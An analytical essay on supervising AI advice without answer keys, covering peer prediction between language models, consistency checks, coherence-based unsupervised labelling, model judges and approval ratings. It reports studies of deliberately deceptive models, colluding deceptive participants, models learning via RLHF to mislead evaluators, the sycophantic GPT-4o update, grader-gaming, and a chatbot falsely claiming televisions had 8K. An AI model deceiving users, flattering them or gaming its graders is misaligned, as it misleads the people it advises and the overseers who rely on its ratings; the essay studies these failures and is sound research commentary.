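Lehmann describes two experiments on self-resolving markets, both with simpler designs than Srinivasan and colleagues'. In Ahlstrom-Vij's experiment, markets that settled on their closing price estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary prediction markets did. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have known which kind of market they were in. Slamka and colleagues' experiment had only 78 participants. Its self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

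Forsell and colleagues ran a prediction market in which psychologists bet on whether published findings would replicate, and it got 75% of them right. The replications took so long that the organisers paid the traders according to final prices, and nobody objected. But while they were trading, the psychologists expected payment based on the replications, so they had the incentives of an ordinary market. The market's accuracy therefore can't show how people behave when they know that only the closing price counts.

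### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. The method scores one participant's answer (the source) by how much it helps another model, the expert, predict a different participant's answer (the target). The expert can be far weaker than the participants.

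The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob. It contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer, which is the source. The program calculates the probability that the expert would write Bob's answer, the target, word for word. It repeats the calculation with all of Alice's answers removed. The source's score is the sum, over all targets and experts, of

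log *P*(target | source) − log *P*(target).

A source that raises the log-probability of a target from −120 to −112 earns 8 points. Both prompts include Bob's earlier answers, so the source gains little by revealing Bob's usual style.

The hope is that informed answers predict uninformed ones better than the reverse. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but someone who was fooled by it can't predict the correct solution.

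For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and used the correct answers only to measure results. The participants were four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used preference training (DPO) on 120,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer had a high peer-prediction score and the other a low one.

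This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training instead on pairs built from a model judge's ratings restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The result is impressive for such a small expert, but it shows only that the scores can undo planted deception, which is easier than correcting sincere mistakes. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. Qiu and colleagues also took the recovery as a sign that the method withstands optimisation pressure. The recovery is weak evidence of this, because the model was trained on stored pairs and had no chance to find new answers that exploit the expert.

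### Weak experts and strong judges

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive answers. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally did better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The team's explanation is that a weaker expert relies more on what participants tell it, so honest answers help it more and deceptive ones do more damage.

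The pattern has exceptions. In a separate test, the team compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. The honest copy scored higher on 80.4% of questions when a 360-million-parameter expert scored a 3-billion-parameter model. But the best result, 80.6%, came from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When a 3-billion-parameter expert scored a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on only 44.3% of questions, which is worse than chance.

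Detecting deception also differs from detecting errors. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
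| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations with a yes-or-no label are always low, and that the correlation between average score and average accuracy across fields is 0.50. That explains why the correlations are small, but not why one is negative. They recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, but it requires an answer key for some questions that resemble the ones that cannot be checked.

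The results also vary by field. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in science because models' prior beliefs differ less there. Advice about working hours is probably more like the humanities and general knowledge.

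### The conditions and the problem of collusion

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score. If everyone gives the same answer regardless of the question, the score is zero, as in the self-resolving market.

They call the shared prior unrealistic, so they also proved an approximate version for a large, varied pool whose priors come from the same distribution. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

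(16*V*/ε) log(*V*/ε + |*A*|/δ),

where *V* limits how strongly answers are related and how far priors differ, ε is the most that a participant can gain by lying, |*A*| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With *V* = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula gives nearly 1,500 of each. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives more than a million. The method may well work with far fewer, but the training run, with four participants and one expert, can't rely on this theorem.

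Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem covers participants that lie together. They tested this case with four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a smaller, 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

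Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method simply rewards resemblance to an honest majority. Weak experts still did well in tests with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Results were similar with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. These results make the worry about majority resemblance less serious for deliberate deception, but every test compared honest answers with misleading ones, and none covered cases where most participants sincerely believe the same falsehood.

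### Errors that models share

The theorems define honesty as reporting what one believes, so a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training counts as honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that an honest participant's average score is proportional to the *mutual information* between its answer and the others', which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information can be just as high when the participants share a false belief.

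Suppose ten models answer the director's question. Seven, trained on the same press releases, answer that a four-day week keeps staff for three years. The other three correctly answer that the trials were too short to tell. The expert at first assigns both answers equal probability, and after seeing a source, it assigns an 80% probability to a target agreeing with it. The source scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, for each target that agrees and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, for each that doesn't. Over the nine other models, the press-release answer averages about +0.01 and the correct answer −0.61. Preference training on these scores would push the three correct models toward the wrong answer. The scores would be the same if the trials had lasted three years and the models had given the same answers.

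If all ten models had treated the press releases as true and the expert had expected that, every score would have been about zero, and training on those scores would not have corrected the mistake.

The best defence is that a well-informed model may have learned about the mistake as well as the truth. If it answers that press releases promise lasting results but the trials ran for only six months, the expert could use that to predict the majority's answer. Bayesian truth serum works similarly, because a correct minority can score well if it is larger than the majority expected. Prelec and colleagues later turned the idea into a rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer. In their studies the rule was right more often than the majority, but Lehmann cites later work that found no significant advantage.

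Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing the best model from each company is therefore a poor way to get independent respondents. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accept the wrong answers they would have given.

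Recent results are consistent with this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Part of this correlation does not come from shared training data, because an unexpected event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, with a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are worth only about 1.2 independent ones, by the standard formula *n*/(1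 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation.

Adding copies of one model helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that 1,000 agents running on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. It attributes part of the similarity to preference training, which Qiu and colleagues used. The estimate may be too low for ordinary questions, since one of the tests, TruthfulQA, concentrates on common misconceptions. But a self-resolving market could have hundreds of such agents and still lack the independent information that its theorem requires.

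A developer can make the respondents more independent by giving them different evidence. For the charity, one model could read the trial reports, another the payroll records of employers that switched years ago, and a third interviews with people who resigned. Their answers could then agree because of what they read, not only because of common training data. If all three reported a rebound in the third year, that would be evidence of one, unless the documents repeated the same mistake.

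## Checking a model's answers against each other

Several answers from a single model can also expose a mistake. Suppose the charity's director asks a model about staff turnover next year. The model estimates a 60% chance that turnover will stay below 10% and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, and a developer can see that without payroll records or a second model. A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers to related questions obey a rule that correct answers must obey.

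### What a contradiction proves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models on sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so Argentina's chance of surviving it must be at least as high as its chance of winning the tournament. If a model's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. A model can also pass with answers that are all wrong, as long as they are consistent with each other.

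"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested whether Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, gives equivalent positions the same rating. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the correct rating. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that evolved positions to maximise the inconsistency found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate on questions selected by a person or a training process.

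Language models in 2023 were much less consistent. GPT-4's violation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.2 on 10.9% of pairs consisting of a question and its opposite, and on 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities. In a legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record.

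These models are long out of date, but one experiment still matters for training because it made a model obey one rule without making it more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its failure rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions.

A developer could write similar rules for advice. If a model recommends the four-day week to a charity with nobody to run the helpline on the fifth day, it shouldn't advise against it for an otherwise identical charity with volunteers who can cover that day. Such rules can also apply to preferences. If a model recommends a four-day week over a nine-day fortnight, a nine-day fortnight over early Fridays, and early Fridays over a four-day week, its recommendations contradict each other whatever the charity values. But the questions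 being compared have to match in every other respect, which is harder to arrange for advice than for chess.

### A price for inconsistent forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The trader bets in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule, where moving the price of an event from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't.

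Suppose a model gives probability *p* to a claim and *q* to its negation. The trader moves the first price to *x* and the second to 1 − *x*, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is

- 2 ln *x* − ln(*p*(1 − *q*)) if the claim is true,
- 2 ln(1 − *x*) − ln((1 − *p*)*q*) if it is false.

Raising *x* increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. That happens at

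*x* = √(*p*(1 − *q*)) / [√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

Putting this value back into either line gives the guaranteed profit,

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)),

which is also the formula in the appendix by Paleka and colleagues.

The director's two forecasts are *p* = *q* = 0.6, so the trader moves both prices to 0.5. The trader loses 0.182 on the claim that turns out true and gains 0.223 on the other, for a profit of about 0.041 whichever claim is true. A pair of forecasts fails the check if this profit is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The check is stricter when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they give the trader about 0.057.

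Suppose another model gives 0.9 to low turnover and 0.1 to its negation. These probabilities sum to 1, so the guaranteed profit is zero. If turnover then reaches 15%, this model's Brier penalty is 0.81 on both questions, while the inconsistent model's average is 0.26. A model that answers 50% to everything also passes this check.

Checks on conditional forecasts are harder to pass by accident, and they cover the course of action whose outcome nobody will observe. But they can't establish that the advice is good. In the earlier example of restless and contented staff, forecasts of 54% with the change and 75% without it made a helpful change look harmful. Half of the charities changed, so an overall forecast of 64.5% is consistent with those two forecasts, even though they still make the change look harmful.

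### Consistency as a guide to accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on models from 2024. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asked the models each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

The table shows how strongly each kind of inconsistency correlated with forecasting error. F is the model's forecast, and a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores.

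| Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| F(P and Q) is within the limits set by F(P) and F(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of P get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, F(P) is no higher than F(Q) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
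| F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| F(P) is the weighted average of F(P given Q) and F(P given not Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| F(P or Q) is within the limits set by F(P) and F(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules at the top did well on both sets of questions. A developer can apply them today to a forecast about the charity's third year. The team released 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028 for this purpose.

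But the study compared at most 14 forecasters, and with so few, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.5. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures. The checks may therefore partly measure general ability.

A stronger test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether it becomes more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's corrected prices, such as *x* above, and repeated the correction up to four times. The next table shows the results on the news questions after four corrections. Lower is better in every column.

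| Rule enforced | Violation of that rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Same forecast for two wordings | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Weighted average | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing the negation rule almost eliminated violations of it, but the forecasts became less accurate and the violation of the first conditional rule rose from 0.062 to 0.131. The other two corrections slightly improved accuracy, probably because they average several estimates of the same probability, which reduces noise. The team concluded that enforcing consistency did not reliably improve accuracy. It also warned that a model trained on these checks could learn to game them, and suggested having an adversary write new checks that the model is likely to fail.

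### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers have tried training models by rewarding them for agreeing with themselves. In *majority voting*, the model answers each question several times, the most common answer serves as the answer key, and every answer that matches it earns the reward. *Self-certainty* instead rewards the model's confidence in its own answers.

Majority voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the rest. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 15 independent answers is right 79% of the time. If it is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time. Suppose the model is 60% accurate on two thirds of the questions and 40% accurate on the others, and is trained until it always gives the answer it originally gave more often. Its average accuracy rises from 53% to 67%, but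 it now gets the other third wrong every time, and its answers to each of those questions all agree.

A model can also collect the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Voting eventually failed this way for the general-purpose model in the runs by Rahman and colleagues. In those runs, only models with extra mathematical pre-training benefited from voting, and no model benefited from self-certainty.

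The team did get voting to work for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by first training it to imitate worked solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, including the full reasoning. Voting then produced modest gains on new problems, and substantially larger ones if the model had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Imitating only the final solutions did not make voting work, even with the extra text. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model's reasoning supports its answers. However, they had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so the model's training relied on an answer key before the voting began, and a developer has no such key for the director's question.

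### Looking for labels that fit together

Agreement across different questions is harder to fake than agreement among repeated answers to one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it in a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The method labels a large set of claims as true or false, choosing the labels to maximise

*U* = α Σ log *P*(label of claim *i* | all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

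The first term measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. Labels that follow an idea the model already has, such as mathematical correctness, predict each other well. But labels that are all "true" do too, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking both "reply A is better than reply B" and its reverse as true.

Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, assigns it the most probable label according to the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises *U*, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The model then trains on the final labels.

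The results were close to those from training on correct labels. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels (%) | Comparison labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's label per pair) |
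| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the last task, so these labels elicited an ability that human labels would have hidden. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way, then used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, although the scores came from another Anthropic reward model.

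The method can't find a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. When the team wrote a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. The same problem arises with how the charity weighs tired staff against waiting callers, because agreement among a model's labels can't show what this charity wants. The method may work for better-known groups. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer the values of different groups and matched correct labels on every dataset. But on a survey of global opinion, ICM brought no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia, and results for Brazil got worse.

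### How much the coherence contributes

The original results look less remarkable in light of *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tried much simpler methods on the same tasks. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Most of the benefit on some tasks therefore came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

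On TruthfulQA, information about the correct answers had also leaked into the contradiction rule. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule required all answers to a question that had the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asked for the largest European city that isn't a national capital, and the rule required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to be marked all true or all false. A model that knows London is a capital can then correctly mark all four false. The leak probably explains only part of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without the rule.

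When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size because they had trouble reproducing it at all. With the published code, the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

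In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied cases where labels can be consistent with each other because they follow something other than truth. They added remarks to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, but almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Labels for advice about working hours could easily fail in the same way, by separating claims that favour employees from claims that favour employers.

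Value judgements caused a different failure. When the researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with claims about what governments ought to do, the methods labelled the political claims about as confidently as the mathematics. A model trained on such labels might present "a rested team is worth the delay" to the director as firmly as it would an established fact.

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models and replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute but is based on the same idea, so a stronger model or the full algorithm might do better. However, the failures would be hard to notice in practice, because developers most need these methods where they have no labels to test them against.

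### Where the improvement comes from

A consistency score depends on the facts only through the model's own answers, so any improvement must come from what the model already knows. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make this precise. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set,

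χ = log₂ *P*(*a*₁) + log₂ *P*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ *P*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it and split equally among four combinations of other sauces. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, both at 35% against 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, because each of the other pairs has a probability of only 17.5%. Coherence favours answers that share an explanation. This helps when the explanation is true, but coherence also favours a misconception that accounts for many answers.

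The main theorem says that, among methods of this type, the best guarantee comes from the model whose expectations are closest to the facts. The guarantee also requires *N* correctly labelled answers. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ))/*N*], where *G* = −2χ* + log₂ e

and χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. Suppose a model knows the subject so well that it gives the complete set of correct answers a probability of about one in a thousand (χ* = −10). Guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 95% confidence still takes more than 5,000 labelled answers. The method may need far fewer in practice, but with no labels the theorem guarantees nothing, and Qiu, Ismail and colleagues offer only a conjecture for that case. In their experiments, pushing too hard for coherence also made the answers settle on a narrow set too early.

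### Tying some answers to facts

Consistency becomes more useful when a developer can settle some of the answers with outside evidence. The first sample reply to the director concluded from six hours a week of avoidable meetings that staff could give up a 7.5-hour day. A model trained only for consistency could withdraw the conclusion, or it could raise the meetings to eight hours a week. Both changes remove the contradiction and earn the same reward. If the charity's calendars confirm the six hours, the model has to withdraw the conclusion, so the developer can use a fact about meetings to test a claim about the working week.

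The fixed answers can be about a different subject, although the benefit is then less certain. Canavan and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no other method without labels for the commands exceeded 75%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's score was only 67%. Combining such labels with a consistency objective sometimes helped but did not reliably fix the problems with political leaning or overconfidence.

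An early outcome can also determine what a model's longer-term forecast should be. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that turnover will stay below 10% in the first year after the change, and a 48% chance that it will stay below 10% in each of the first three years. If turnover reaches 10% in the first year, the answer to the three-year question is no, and it is known two years early. If turnover stays below 10% that year, consistency requires the model to raise its three-year forecast to 60%, since 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. But that 60% is the model's own estimate for the remaining two years, which the first year's result has not tested.

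## Judging the part of the advice that no check reaches

Suppose a reply to the charity's director ends "I recommend starting in September", and a developer has scored every fact and forecast in it. The scores would be the same if the reply ended "I recommend keeping five days" instead. They also don't show whether the reply addressed the director's worry about the third year, left out something important, or weighed tired staff against waiting callers as this charity would.

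The same facts can lead to different advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 South Korean pension savers in which two frontier models, given identical information, gave substantively different advice. The savers typically made about half of the change their adviser suggested, which altered how much risk they took but not how efficiently they took it.

In some fields, AI advice can be checked against a theory of good choices. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, who compared AI advice on saving and spending with standard economic models. Following the advice would bring people closer to the models' recommendations, although the advice handled sudden changes in income poorly. No such model covers a charity with a helpline, so someone has to judge the reply as a whole.

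### Asking experts to compare whole replies

An expert can notice an omission that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But experts often disagree, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found when ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a model. As with advice, no answer key shows which proposal is better. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the other pair's preferences.

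| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, which reflects both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Without the filter, agreement was no higher after discussion. Even among confident researchers, the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be due to chance, since the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

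For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that experts agree with the chosen label 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. This filter removes close calls, and the director's question might well be one.

In the recorded discussions, the researchers disagreed in 17% of cases because one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Talking can clear up a misreading, and an experiment may show whose expectation was right. But the charity's director should set the weights for the charity, so a panel of consultants shouldn't outvote the director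 on how long callers may wait.

*Debate* is a more structured form of criticism, where one model argues for the four-day week, another argues against it, and a judge decides. The opponent has a reason to point out that the trials lasted only six months, which the judge might have missed. This should help most with mistakes that are easy to recognise once pointed out, but it could also reward the more persuasive debater. The TASTE discussions are only indirect evidence about debate, because the researchers weren't assigned opposing sides and the study measured agreement, not whether the chosen research would have succeeded. The discussions were also brief; a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

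### Using a model as the judge

A model judge is cheap enough to mark every answer in a training run. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the researchers' label on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the other models Baig and colleagues tested scored within the margin of error of guessing. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human experts. Fable 5 already matched the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

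Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points.

Good advice usually answers the question asked, so this bias may do less harm here. It matters when the best reply challenges the question. If the charity's real problem is six hours a week of pointless meetings, a reply that says so may be more useful than a careful comparison of working weeks, but a judge with this bias would probably mark that reply down.

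A model may also learn to give answers that its judge will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing high ratings from an AI grader, though this is a reviewer's impression rather than a measurement.

### Approval at the end of the conversation

The director is better informed about the charity's aims than any expert or model, so the director's rating is worth asking for. But a rating given straight after the reply depends on what the reply has led the director to expect.

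Developers have long trained models on such ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models, now old, that learned from this training to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. The study also tested rewarding a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A developer who rewards only the checkable part of advice could therefore get sound advice that people don't find convincing.

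The best-known failure of approval ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

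OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such qualitative concerns even when user tests look good.

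The user tests couldn't independently confirm much, because they included the same kind of thumbs ratings as the new reward. If users like being agreed with, both the tests and the reward will favour an agreeable model. The case doesn't show how much of the damage came from the ratings alone, since OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

Later research supports the concern about sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that models' advice was more sycophantic than advice from people recruited online, and that it made users less inclined to act considerately in personal conflicts. There may be simple ways to reduce sycophancy. According to Stanford (2026), the same team found that telling a model to begin with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

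People can also like advice that does not change their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some decided alone. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they gave.

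### Ratings after the consequences

A developer can instead ask the person for a rating once they know how things turned out. Real consequences may take years, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. A simulated user talks to the advising model and makes a decision, a second model predicts the outcome, and a judge rates the conversation given that outcome. The second model doesn't see the conversation, so the advising model can't influence the prediction by sounding optimistic.

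Suppose the director values a successful change at +1, a failed one at −1 and no change at 0, and the true chance of success is 40%. Changing is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. If a reply convinces the director that success is 90% likely, the change looks worth +0.8, and an immediate rating will reflect that. In an accurate simulation, 60% of the changes fail regardless of what the reply claimed, so the average hindsight rating is −0.2. Exaggeration is no longer rewarded, and advising against the change earns more. But if the simulator uses a 70% chance of success, the change averages +0.4 and training favours the wrong recommendation, because hindsight ratings can't correct the simulator's errors.

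Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping advice. The chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer could not. One version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from a larger Llama model's immediate ratings, and another learned from the larger model's hindsight ratings. Then 200 people used one or the other to shop for a product with a required feature. A purchase without the feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

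| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Customers' rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned whether the product had the feature they needed. In an example from the paper, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

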